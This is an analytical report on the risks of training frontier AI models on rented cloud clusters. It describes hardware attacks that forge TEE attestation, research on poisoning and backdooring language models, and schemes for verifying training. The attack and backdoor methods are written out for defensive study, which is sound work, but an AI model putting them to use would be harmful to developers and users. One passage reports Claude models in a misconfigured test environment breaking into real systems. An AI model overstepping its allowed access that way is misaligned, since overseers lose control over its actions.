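Researchers have known about the weakness since at least 2019, when Lee, Jung and colleagues published *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*. They monitored the memory traffic of an Intel SGX processor, which encrypted the contents but not the addresses, and used the pattern of addresses to recover confidential data from a spell checker and a data cache. Estimates from that period put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000, so companies that relied on TEEs could dismiss the attack as impractical outside a laboratory.

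These attacks then became much cheaper. BadRAM, published in 2024, broke SEV-SNP's attestation with about $10 of equipment and one-time access to a memory module (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025, *BadRAM*). Intel and AMD responded with checks that run when the server starts.

**Battering RAM (autumn 2025)** showed that these checks were not enough. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built an interposer that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. The attack works because the memory encryption doesn't check that the data it reads is the latest version. An attacker needs brief access to the motherboard and control of the server's software. The attack affects both SGX and SEV-SNP, and the researchers used it to extract protected data from servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

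**WireTap (autumn 2025)**, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, also worked on DDR4, but its interposer only observed memory traffic. Because the encryption was deterministic, the researchers could recognize repeated ciphertext and use it to recover an SGX attestation key. An attacker with that key can pass off an unprotected machine as genuine SGX hardware. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that WireTap mainly breaks secrecy, while Battering RAM mainly breaks integrity.

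Both attacks applied to Intel's third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory. Current AI servers use DDR5, which offered some reassurance until October 28, 2025.

**TEE.fail (October 2025)** extended the WireTap team's approach to DDR5. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000 and that a hobbyist could do the work. The attacker must also control the server's operating system. The attack would fit into an ordinary repair visit. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes an account that it takes three minutes, while the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says about 15.

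On Intel machines, the team stole the key that certifies a server's attestation keys. The server was fully patched, and Intel's verification system gave it the highest rating. The stolen key let the researchers sign a TDX report for any computer, including one with no protection. According to the same forum post, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still verified at the highest level.

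Researchers recovered a signing key from a confidential virtual machine (CVM) on an AMD Zen 5 server. Ciphertext hiding was on, but it does not protect against a device on the memory bus. The key was being used by OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library whose code already followed the usual advice to keep its timing independent of secret values.

**DDRop (September 2026)** used a device costing less than $200 to make some of the processor's writes to DDR5 memory disappear, so the processor later read old data as if it were current. Researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google developed the attack (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026). The attacker needs control of the host's software, including the BIOS, and one short visit to install the device. The rest of the attack runs in software.

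DDRop's effect on Intel's TDX depends partly on TDX's settings. In the default mode, the researchers switched a victim's CVM into debugging mode, copied its memory, and then restored the original state so that its attestation looked normal. TDX's optional mode, which stores a check value with each piece of memory, prevents this. But in both modes, the researchers could start a CVM with their own software and make the processor sign a report showing somebody else's approved software. DDRop also interferes with CVMs on AMD servers, although the team describes forged attestation only for Intel.

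| Attack | Memory | Missing property | Equipment | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Freshness | Under €50 | Protected data extracted |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Encryption that varies | About $1,000 | SGX attestation key stolen |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Encryption that varies | Under $1,000 | Key for TDX reports stolen; signing key taken from an AMD CVM |
| DDRop | DDR5 | Freshness | Under $200 | Victim's memory read; TDX report forged |

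The lower equipment prices mainly add attackers with small budgets, such as a single bribed technician. A government or large company that wanted a frontier model would have paid $170,000. For a developer training abroad and worried about the host itself, it matters more that researchers can now forge the evidence the developer checks before releasing its keys.

### Genuine signatures on false reports

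TEE.fail and DDRop undermine attestation in different ways, and a defense against one may not stop the other.

Someone who uses TEE.fail to steal a key from a server in one country could use it to sign attestation reports for a machine in another. Chuang and colleagues recommend keeping a list of approved CPUs, which would make a key stolen outside the leased hall useless. But the host has physical access to every CPU on the list, and the list doesn't help if the host steals a key from one of them.

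In a DDRop attack, the approved processor signs the false report while in the right building and running current firmware. The attacker doesn't need to steal a key, so the developer has no stolen key to revoke, and every check the developer can make remotely succeeds. Proof of location doesn't protect against DDRop because it doesn't show what sits between the CPU and its memory.

Intel is also retiring SGX, and its Xeon 7 will be the last processor to include it, according to LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026). Since TDX relies on SGX enclaves to sign its reports, Intel will have to sign them elsewhere, possibly somewhere that keeps the signing keys out of ordinary memory. That would remove TEE.fail's most valuable target but would not fix the weakness in memory encryption that the attack exploits. Chuang and colleagues also took an application's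 own key from its enclave on a blockchain network called Secret, without attacking Intel's signing enclaves. Only the same memory encryption protects a checkpoint key in a CVM.

### What this means for the GPUs

NVIDIA's confidential mode relies on software in the CVM to confirm that the attested GPU is the one doing the work. If an attacker can forge the CVM's report, the developer can no longer trust that confirmation.

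TEE.fail demonstrated this with two applications, one for running code notebooks and one for chatting with a language model. Both used dstack, a software kit that helps developers move programs into TDX. The researchers presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own and passed NVIDIA's attestation while the work ran without any TEE protection. SecurityWeek describes the stolen CPU keys as a way to compromise NVIDIA's system, which is accurate for the attestation but could wrongly suggest that the researchers broke the GPU itself.

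None of these papers shows anyone reading the memory of a GPU in confidential mode, decrypting its PCIe traffic or extracting its identity key. A board inserted next to the CPU can't reach the GPU's memory, because that memory is inside the GPU's package.

For a training run, the difference is only partly reassuring, because a developer deceived by a forged report would send its checkpoint key to a machine that the host controls completely. The host could then decrypt the checkpoint without attacking a protected GPU. It could also read any new training data and code that the developer sends to the machine.

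Copying the weights from the CPU's encrypted memory looks much harder, at least with the methods behind WireTap and TEE.fail, which depend on recognizing values that come from a small set of possibilities. A 16-byte block of encrypted memory holds eight weights at two bytes each, which allows up to 2<sup>128</sup> combinations, far too many to list. The TEE.fail device also recorded only one of a server's memory channels, and a TDX machine has at least 16. The realistic targets for TEE.fail are small secrets such as keys. DDRop is a greater threat to the weights, because an attacker can read the memory of a CVM in debugging mode unencrypted.

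All four attacks were on Intel or AMD processors, so they don't show how well the memory of NVIDIA's Vera CPU would resist a similar attack. A developer planning to train on Vera Rubin racks would want an independent test before assuming that Vera's memory is more secure.

### The vendors' replies

The TEE.fail researchers told Intel about the attack in April 2025, NVIDIA in June and AMD in August, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. Intel and AMD replied publicly on the day the attack was published.

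Intel confirms in its statement *TEE.fail* (2025) that the attack extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6, but says that such physical attacks remain out of scope. Intel also told the researchers that new microcode cannot change how these chips encrypt memory. AMD says in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that Battering RAM falls outside SEV-SNP's published threat model and that it plans no mitigations. It says the same about TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

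NVIDIA acknowledged the TEE.fail findings and was reportedly preparing a statement. The findings are more awkward for NVIDIA than for the two CPU makers, because NVIDIA aims, according to its white paper, to protect against interposers on DDR memory, and they do not.

Intel has since stated more explicitly that neither TDX mode protects against physical replay attacks. This limitation appears in a table in a technical paper first released in November 2025 and revised in April 2026 (Intel, 2026). Intel had therefore documented the gap months before the appearance of DDRop, the attack that exploits it.

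Vendors can fairly argue that they didn't deceive customers, because their technical documents already excluded physical attacks. TEEs also reduce the risks that most cloud customers worry about, which come from hackers and from administrators who never enter the data hall.

But customers also buy these products because they don't want to trust the operator, and sellers encourage this. The Ars Technica article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) describes "exaggerated promises and misconceptions" among companies large and small. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider. They list data center insiders, supply chain tampering and government orders as ways for an attacker to gain access. The TEE.fail team advises users to make sure they trust their cloud provider. If a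 developer turned to confidential computing because it didn't trust its host, this advice removes much of the reason for using it.

### Guards and locked halls

The obvious defense is to keep people away from the servers. Fences, cameras, locked cages and escorts cost little compared with a cluster, and they work well against outsiders. A cloud company that wants to protect its customers already has most of these measures.

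Physical security works less well against people who are allowed in the building. Technicians regularly have a legitimate reason to open a server and replace its memory, and DDRop needs only one such visit. Requiring two people to be present makes the attack harder for a lone technician, but it doubles the labor for each repair and doesn't help if both people follow the same manager's orders.

The developer could instead post its own guards and technicians. Staffing one position around the clock takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours. Twenty positions would need about 100 people, or $20 million a year at $200,000 each. Anthropic pays SpaceX more than that for a single day of computing. The main obstacle, rather than money, is that the host has to agree to give up control over access to part of its own building, and the developer's guards have to be able to refuse entry to the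 owner. They can't realistically do that if the police come with the owner.

### Inspections and seals

Inspectors can look for devices that don't belong in a server. A 72,000-GPU cluster with eight GPUs per server has 9,000 servers. If opening, checking and closing each server takes ten minutes, a full inspection takes 1,500 working hours, plus the time to shut each machine down, restart it and repeat its attestation. The result would be valid only for the day of the inspection.

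Random checks are cheaper. If a host has tampered with *k* of *N* servers and the inspectors open *s* of them, the chance of finding at least one is roughly

1 − (1 − k/N)<sup>s</sup>

If 90 of 9,000 servers have been tampered with, opening 300 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one has been tampered with, the chance falls to about 3%. Key handling therefore matters, because it determines how many servers a thief must compromise. If every server receives the same checkpoint key, one is enough. If each server holds a separate key for its own share of a trillion-weight model, a thief would need at least 11 servers to collect the full training state, and opening 300 would have about a 31% chance of finding at least one of those 11. Opening a new random sample every week would improve the odds further.

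These figures assume that an inspector recognizes a tampered server. A trained person should be able to see an interposer on an otherwise normal memory module, but might miss an altered module that looks ordinary. The developer could buy its own memory and photograph or X-ray samples, but this would delay every replacement. The developer also can't rely on the server's behavior to reveal an interposer. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, but DDRop's runs at full speed (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

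Seals keep an inspection useful for longer by showing whether anyone has opened a server since. Each legitimate repair breaks a seal, so someone has to record the reason and apply a new one. If the host's staff do this, the host can open a server and hide that it did. If only the developer's staff may do it, they have to attend every repair, and failed servers stay out of service until they arrive.

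A stronger version would make the server erase its keys when the case opens. The thief would then lose access to the current memory, but a faulty sensor could also stop a training run across thousands of servers. Protection in the chip itself doesn't solve the problem either, because an interposer sits outside the processor, and a sensor that protects only the processor's package would not necessarily detect it. According to *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026), AMD is building tamper resistance into some of its silicon, apparently its Versal Gen 2 family rather than its server CPUs.

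Inspections and seals can work in a building that the host runs, but only if the developer can inspect servers of its choice without warning, use its own inspectors and stop the training run if the host refuses an inspection. Many hosts would dislike these conditions, but a host that can delay an inspection by an hour may have time to remove a device that took minutes to install.

### Better memory encryption

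If memory encryption provided freshness and never repeated its ciphertext, the processor would reject old data, and someone listening on the memory bus could not recognize repeated values. This would remove the weaknesses behind all four attacks without relying on guards, even if the host installed an interposer in every server.

Intel's first SGX chips included something close to it, a counter tree that took up a quarter of the protected memory. At that ratio, a server with 2 terabytes (TB) of protected memory would lose about 500 gigabytes. De Meulemeester and Wilke note that Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned this kind of strong cryptography.

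The trade-off might differ between training and general cloud computing. The GPUs do nearly all the arithmetic in training, so a slower CPU would matter less if it only loaded data and sent commands. But in today's confidential mode, traffic between servers also passes through the CPU's memory, so slowing that memory would directly delay the run. If network cards could reach the GPUs directly, strong CPU memory encryption would slow training less.

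Intel's lower-overhead measures don't fully protect memory. TDX's optional check values take up space that the memory would otherwise use to correct errors. They need no extra memory bandwidth, but they make the server less reliable, which is a problem in a large cluster, and they don't provide freshness. Intel also suggests that programmers mix changing random values into sensitive data before each write. This takes extra storage and is practical for a few keys, but hardly for a whole operating system and training program.

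Another approach is to put the memory in the same package as the processor, as GPUs do. De Meulemeester and Wilke consider this the other principled solution, but it limits the amount of memory and prevents the owner from adding more or replacing a failed part. Academic designs such as *SecDDR* (2022) try to protect the connection to ordinary memory modules with less overhead. All of these designs would require new hardware, and the developer would still have to trust the chipmaker.

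Microcode can't add the missing guarantees, so a developer that leases Intel or AMD servers today will probably lack them until the machines are replaced. Until then, the security of its keys depends on who can open the servers and whether anyone independent of the host is watching.

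## Tampering with the model during training

A host that gets inside a confidential virtual machine (CVM) can steal the model or tamper with its training run. Tampering involves no large data transfer out of the building, so a developer watching for theft would not notice it.

Tampering might make the model worse. A competitor could gain from that, and the developer might well blame its own training recipe. A more serious possibility is a backdoor, a behavior that stays hidden until a trigger, such as a certain phrase, appears in the input. Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the trigger.

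### How little altered data can matter

Data poisoning means altering training data to teach a model something the attacker wants. Researchers used to measure the poisoned data as a percentage of the dataset, which made large training runs look safer, because an attacker would have to plant a lot of text to make up even 0.1% of a huge dataset.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training text. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents didn't work,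 but 250 worked at every size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Smaller experiments gave similar results for a backdoor that switched the model's language and for one, planted during fine-tuning, that made the model comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language backdoor. The team didn't test whether any backdoor planted in the original training would survive the safety training that commercial models receive afterward.

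Adding clean data can also make poisoning stronger, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A second copy, fine-tuned on those lists alone, never answered in German. After the team added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the model replied in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others, although no list contained a German word.

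According to the researchers, the task and the name always appear together in the poisoned lists, so the lists don't show which one goes with German, and the model mostly connects it with the task. Adding clean examples of the same task without the name shows that German depends on the name. The effect also appeared with a harmful trait. A model trained only on examples of cheating on tasks gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, compared with 15.7% when those examples were mixed with clean ones and 4.3% for the untrained model. A developer that tests a suspicious batch of data by training a small model on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that the batch is harmless.

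Neither study involved a host. Both teams put the altered examples into the data before training. Someone who can edit public web pages might be able to do the same, so a developer that trains at home faces this risk too. Clarke and colleagues worked with models of at most 8 billion weights and did not test pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. The studies don't show that a host could control a frontier model with only 250 documents. But a host that controlled the CVMs could also change code and weights, and neither study measured how much damage that would do.

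### Signing the data and the code

A developer that suspects its host knows exactly which data and code it approved, so unlike a developer filtering text from the web, it can reject any change without judging whether the change is harmful. It can hash every file, sign the list of hashes, and have the program in the CVM reject any file that doesn't match.

Hashing the training data takes almost no time. In one test described below, about 2.7 gigabytes took 2.3 seconds. At that rate, a 16-megabyte batch would take about a hundredth of a second.

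Signatures don't help if the developer approved poisoned text. They also protect only what goes into the computation, so a host that controls the CVM could change the data after the check or alter the results. *Verifiable training* aims to cover the computation as well. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) defines it as a process in which a client starts from a model whose hash it trusts and confirms that the final checkpoint came from running the agreed number of steps on the agreed data with the agreed settings.

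### Repeating a sample of the steps

The most direct check is to repeat some of the training steps on trusted machines and compare the results. If the developer rechecks each step with a probability of 1%, and the host has altered k steps, the chance of catching at least one is about

1 − 0.99<sup>k</sup>

| Altered steps | Chance of catching at least one |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
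| 250 | 92% |
| 500 | 99% |

If 250 poisoned documents each landed in a different training step, rechecking 1% of the steps would probably reveal the tampering, and rechecking 2% would reveal it with over 99% probability. A host that could do its damage in a single step would almost certainly go undetected at either rate.

The formula needs several assumptions:

- The developer picks steps at random, independently of one another, and only after the host has committed to its results, for example by sending hashes of them.
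- The record has no gaps, so that each step starts from exactly the weights and optimizer state that the previous step produced.
- The trusted machines have the correct code and data, and the host can't influence them.
- A recheck always recognizes an altered step.
- The host can't restart the run until the random sample happens to miss its changes.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a system that records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every step and reruns 1% of steps. On models with up to 2 billion weights, it lengthened training by at most 19%. It caught nearly all data changes of the size that earlier studies had found effective for poisoning.

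The mathematical guarantee is weaker in one case than the one given by the simple formula. A recheck compares the full optimizer state, but it checks only the fingerprint and one randomly chosen weight of the model itself. It could miss a change to a few weights that left the optimizer state and the fingerprint intact. Altered data would normally change the optimizer state too, so the formula is a reasonable guide for data poisoning.

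A bigger problem for a developer abroad is that the system repeats the steps on the machine being checked. Liu and Sharma designed it to let researchers trust one another's results, and they assume that the trainer can't tamper with the disguised program that does the checking. This is a strong assumption to make about a host that controls the hypervisor and the building.

The developer would therefore want to repeat the steps elsewhere. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also expect this kind of check to require separate trusted clusters. They list detecting code and data designed to fool a check that repeats only some of the steps as an unsolved problem. But they are writing about states checking each other's compliance, where the trainer itself may be lying. A developer that wrote its own code and chose its own data has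 an easier task.

Rechecking 1% of the steps in a 72,000-GPU run would keep about 720 similar GPUs busy throughout. They would need 23 minutes to repeat a step that took the full cluster 14 seconds. Moving the data may be harder than finding the GPUs. A 90-day run would have about 555,000 of these steps, so the developer would recheck about 5,550. If each recheck needs the full 16 terabytes of training state for a trillion-weight model, the host's site would have to send out about 90 gigabits per second for three months, roughly 9,000 times the 10-megabit-per-second limit that would slow down a thief. A trusted cluster in the same building would avoid sending the data off-site, but the developer would have to guard it from the building's owner.

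*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reduces the amount of data by saving the training state only at intervals. Saving it every 2,000 steps cut storage and transfer by a factor of 1,996. The checker then repeats whole intervals, so all the changes within one interval count as a single change. The 90-day run would have only 278 intervals, and a 1% sample would cover about three of them. If a host made 250 changes within one interval, the chance of catching it would drop from 92% to about 1%.

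OVIG makes up for sparse checking with a financial penalty. A company that trains a model for a customer puts down a deposit and loses some of it if a check fails. This may deter a contractor from skipping work to save money, but it would hardly deter a government that wanted a backdoor in a frontier model. In a test of fine-tuning, the system added 14.3% to the total computation.

### Why honest chips disagree

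A recheck can produce a different result even if nobody has tampered with anything. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of operations matters. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them from left to right, each sum rounds back to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

Different types of GPU split long sums among their processing units differently. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh got identical results when they repeated training on the same type of GPU, but different trained models when they switched types. Each step builds on the last, so the differences grew during training. A simple comparison of hashes between runs on different types of GPU would therefore reject an honest run.

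Srivastava and colleagues computed with extra precision, rounded the results and logged close rounding decisions for the checker to copy. This gave exact matches across three types of NVIDIA GPU. Two parties who disagree can then find the first mismatch by repeatedly halving the run, which would take about 20 comparisons for 555,000 steps. But the checker has to repeat the training, which developers could hardly afford for a frontier run. The method also made the original training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the largest model tested had only 117 million weights. The team left training across many machines for later work.

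OVIG accepts small differences instead. Su and colleagues measured how much gradients varied between honest runs on ten types of GPU and set a limit with a safety margin. Their system caught every ordinary deviation they tried. An attack designed to stay within the limit failed to change the model's behavior as intended. These results are encouraging, but they don't rule out other small changes that would work, and the researchers didn't test attacks on the optimizer state.

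Tolerance also doesn't eliminate false alarms. In the worst test with reused limits, OVIG rejected 1.1% of honest intervals. At that rate, 5,550 rechecks would produce about 60 false alarms, and defective chips could add more.

Using the same GPU model for the training run and the rechecks would remove much of the variation. But the 720 trusted GPUs would still have to add up their results in the same order as the original 72,000, and forcing a fixed order usually slows the computation.

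### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training would let the developer check every step without repeating any. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes it as a way for a trainer to show that it followed a public algorithm without revealing the data or the model. The trainer commits to the data and weights, then produces a proof that the arithmetic connecting them is correct. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), such a proof would expose swapped examples, skipped or reordered updates and changed settings. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that proofs of individual steps can fold into one certificate for a whole run.

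The proof's security comes from mathematics, so an interposer in the host's servers wouldn't help the host forge a proof. But the machine that creates the proof needs access to the data and weights, so the proof doesn't keep them secret from a host that controls that machine.

The main obstacle to using zero-knowledge proofs to verify training is speed. *zkDL* (2023) introduced what it calls the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training. Srivastava and colleagues cite another system from 2024 that needed 22 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million weights, on a batch of 16 images. Liu and Sharma report that a later version of zkDL takes less than a second per step for a model of that size. A trillion-weight model is 100,000 times as large. Even if proving time grew only in proportion to the number of weights, one second would become 28 hours, compared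 with 14 seconds for the training step itself. Frontier batches are also far larger than 16 images.

Peigné, Nguyen and Wang argued in 2026 that zero-knowledge verification of frontier training is possible, but Liu and Sharma call the proposal a formal sketch that relies on dedicated hardware.

Some systems save time by proving only randomly chosen steps, so the odds in the table above apply again. Another option is to prove that a checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. The computation this takes doesn't depend on the length of the run, but the proof would miss a backdoor whose trigger wasn't among the inputs.

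### Hardware evidence about the training

Ordinary attestation shows what software a machine started with, but not what training it then performed. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends attestation to the training itself. Its program runs in an Intel TDX machine with an H100 GPU and hashes the training data, settings, model design and finished model. The processor then signs a report that includes these hashes, which connects a particular model to the data and program that produced it.

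Large datasets stay on the host's disk during training, where the host could swap a record after an initial check. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record when the program reads it. Training reads records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would depend on that order, so PAL\*M multiplies the hashes together:

H = h(d<sub>1</sub>, 1) × h(d<sub>2</sub>, 2) × … × h(d<sub>n</sub>, n)

Here d<sub>i</sub> is a record, i is its position in the dataset, and the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime. The product is the same whatever order the records are read in, but it changes if someone replaces, repeats or moves a record within the dataset.

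Training GPT-2, with 124 million weights, took 0.014% longer with PAL\*M when the data fit in protected memory and 5.61% longer when the program read it from disk. The baseline was the same machine already in confidential mode, so these figures don't include the slowdown from that mode. Hashing takes about the same time per record whatever the model, so its share of training time should shrink for larger models, which do more arithmetic on each record.

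PAL\*M adds the least overhead of these ways to check the training computation, but the team tested it on only one GPU and left proofs of distributed training for future work. Its threat model also excludes physical attacks and side channels. A host that can forge a TDX report, as the DDRop researchers did, could present false PAL\*M evidence for a run it had altered. Rechecking training steps on the developer's own machines could still expose the tampering, because that check doesn't rely on reports from the host's processors.

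## What a developer must trust in a cloud provider

Confidential computing and rechecking training steps reduce how much a developer must trust its host. But the host includes many people and pieces of software with some power over the rented cluster, and hardware protection affects each of them differently.

### Who has power over a rented cluster

| Person or system | Power over a training run | What confidential computing does to the trust |
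| --- | --- | --- |
| Administrators of the hypervisor | Read or change the memory of an ordinary virtual machine; stop any machine | Removes it for memory, as long as the processor has no unpatched flaw; leaves it for stopping machines |
| Operators of the cloud's account system | Create logins, change security settings, copy or delete machines | Reduces it if the developer controls its own keys and logins; otherwise leaves it |
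| Subcontractors | Whatever the staff they work for can do | The same as for that staff |
| Remote management controllers | Restart a server or replace its firmware | Reduces it |
| Server makers that supply firmware | Configure the machine before any other software starts | Reduces it, though malicious firmware helped to break AMD's protection in Fabricked and Mior |
| Chipmakers that supply firmware | Control the protection itself | Leaves it |
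| Repair staff | Open servers, replace parts, attach devices | Leaves it almost entirely |
| Network operators | Record, delay or cut off traffic | Reduces it if the developer encrypts the traffic; leaves it for delays and cuts |

Developers can easily overlook the provider's control plane, the administration interfaces through which staff can shut services down, duplicate them or change their security policies. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a provider usually still has one even if its staff can't log in to customers' machines. If the developer keeps its checkpoint key in the cloud's key service, someone who can rewrite that service's rules may be able to release the key to the wrong machine. A developer can avoid this by running its own key server elsewhere, but it must then secure that server and keep it online.

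Some providers restrict their own staff's access. Amazon's service terms promise that its operators have no access to Nitro machines, and an outside firm has checked the design. The promise gives customers grounds to sue if Amazon breaks it, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that such controls are hard for outsiders to verify.

The management controller, which technicians use to maintain a server remotely, has its own network connection and works even when the main processor is off. It can't read a CVM's memory directly, but the CPU's attestation report doesn't cover the controller's software, so the developer has to trust what the host says about it. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw in MegaRAC, a widely used brand of controller software, to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited.

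### A stolen key and a hidden workforce

The best-documented security failure at a large cloud provider began with Microsoft's account system. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) examined how a hacking group linked to China read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary.

When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, Microsoft's identity system issues a digitally signed token, and the mail server lets in anyone with a valid one. The hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but put this off. A second flaw made the business email system accept tokens signed with that key, so the group could get into essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. It targeted 22 organizations and more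 than 500 people, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion in June 2023, because the department's security team had written its own alert for unusual mailbox access. The alert used a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium license. The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate, partly because other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. It had published a mistaken explanation in September 2023 and left it uncorrected for six months.

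The hackers took email rather than models, and the findings are more than two years old. But a confidential virtual machine (CVM) would not have helped against someone who could log in as a valid user. A developer that lets the cloud provider's identity system control access to its training machines depends on that system's signing keys, which the developer never sees.

The second case concerns the people who maintain a provider's systems. In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department, whose rules limit access to sensitive data to US citizens, nationals and permanent residents. To work within these rules, Microsoft used "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who typed or pasted in the foreign engineers' commands.

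The escorts often worked for subcontractors and knew much less than the engineers they supervised. One staffing firm advertised the job at a starting wage of $18 an hour. It required a clearance, but technical skills were only "highly preferred." The firm's team of about 50 handled hundreds of requests a month from engineers in China. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort told ProPublica. Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that an internal review process checked requests. ProPublica did not show that any engineer had misused the arrangement.

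Soon after the first report, Microsoft confirmed to ProPublica that it had used similar escorts in its Government Community Cloud, a separate service for public bodies. It also said it had told the government about its work for the Defense Department. But the security plan for that work, which ProPublica described in August, did not mention operations in China or foreign engineers. In September 2025 the Defense Department banned vendors from using staff in China on its systems and required them to keep records of maintenance by other foreign engineers, according to ProPublica.

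Confidential computing would have been more useful here than in the email case, since it is meant to stop commands on the host's side from reading a customer's memory. The customer went a long time without knowing about the escorts, which is worrying for a developer. The Pentagon has far more power over its suppliers than an AI company does, yet its former chief information officer was surprised to learn of the escorts. A developer can write nationality rules and a ban on unapproved subcontractors into its contract, but it also needs a way to check who types the commands.

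The public cases from 2026 involve AI developers' suppliers other than cloud providers. In April, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at data-labeling companies had exploited a flaw to get an access key for its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For about two weeks, the key also worked for Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The contractors could use the model but did not obtain its weights, and Anthropic closed the gap the day it found out.

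Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a different failure, which the company had reported on July 30. An outside partner's misconfigured test environment gave Claude models internet access. The models, which were running without cyber safeguards for the tests, then got into real computer systems in three incidents. Although this was a test environment and not a training cluster, a developer that rents machines also relies on someone else's settings to keep them isolated.

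There appears to be no public report of a cloud host stealing a frontier model's weights or altering a training run. That is only slightly reassuring, because it took a customer, a newsroom and a tipster to expose the Microsoft and April cases.

### What developers promise, and against whom

Anthropic lists the attackers that its security is not designed to stop. It protects its strongest models under a standard called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which aims to keep the weights safe from most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic excludes:

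- state-sponsored programs that target it specifically
- about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state
- "sophisticated insiders", people who have access to systems that process model weights or can request it

The last exclusion became this broad in May 2025. Until then, the standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the version history of Anthropic's safety policy (Anthropic, 2026).

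The scope of a developer's security commitments depends partly on whether a cloud company's staff count as insiders. Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the word normally means Anthropic's own employees. On that reading, Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate spies at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and he doubted that it could. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections apply in cloud environments as they do elsewhere. Another Anthropic employee said that theft backed by a cloud company's executives was out of scope.

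The two sides also had different groups in mind. Habryka thought the broad reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had assumed 50 to 100. The employee meant people with authorized access to the weights, and doubted that Anthropic's partners had thousands of them. But the written definition covers access to the machines, so it probably includes a technician who repairs servers in a rented cluster. Habryka seems to have the stronger argument about ordinary language. The dispute makes little difference to a developer's actual exposure, because Habryka doubts that Anthropic could stop theft backed by a host's executives, and Anthropic treats such theft as out of scope.

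Anthropic kept these exclusions in its August 2026 risk report. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company says that no frontier developer can currently stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers who use newly discovered flaws. It expects the problem to grow, partly because new computing capacity is coming online at providers whose security varies. Yet *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) lists both groups as part of the threat to frontier training sites.

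OpenAI and Google DeepMind define the limits of their security commitments differently. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists types of control, such as layered defenses, access management and outside audits, but not the attackers it excludes. In May 2024, OpenAI had also called for AI chips that decrypt weights only after attestation and for better isolation between a data center's customers, but it presented both as proposals to the industry.

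The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security roughly in line with one of RAND's security levels for each dangerous capability, starting at SL2. A site at SL2 is not expected to stop organized crime, an insider or a state. DeepMind has an easier problem than its rivals because it trains on Google's own chips in data centers that Google mostly runs.

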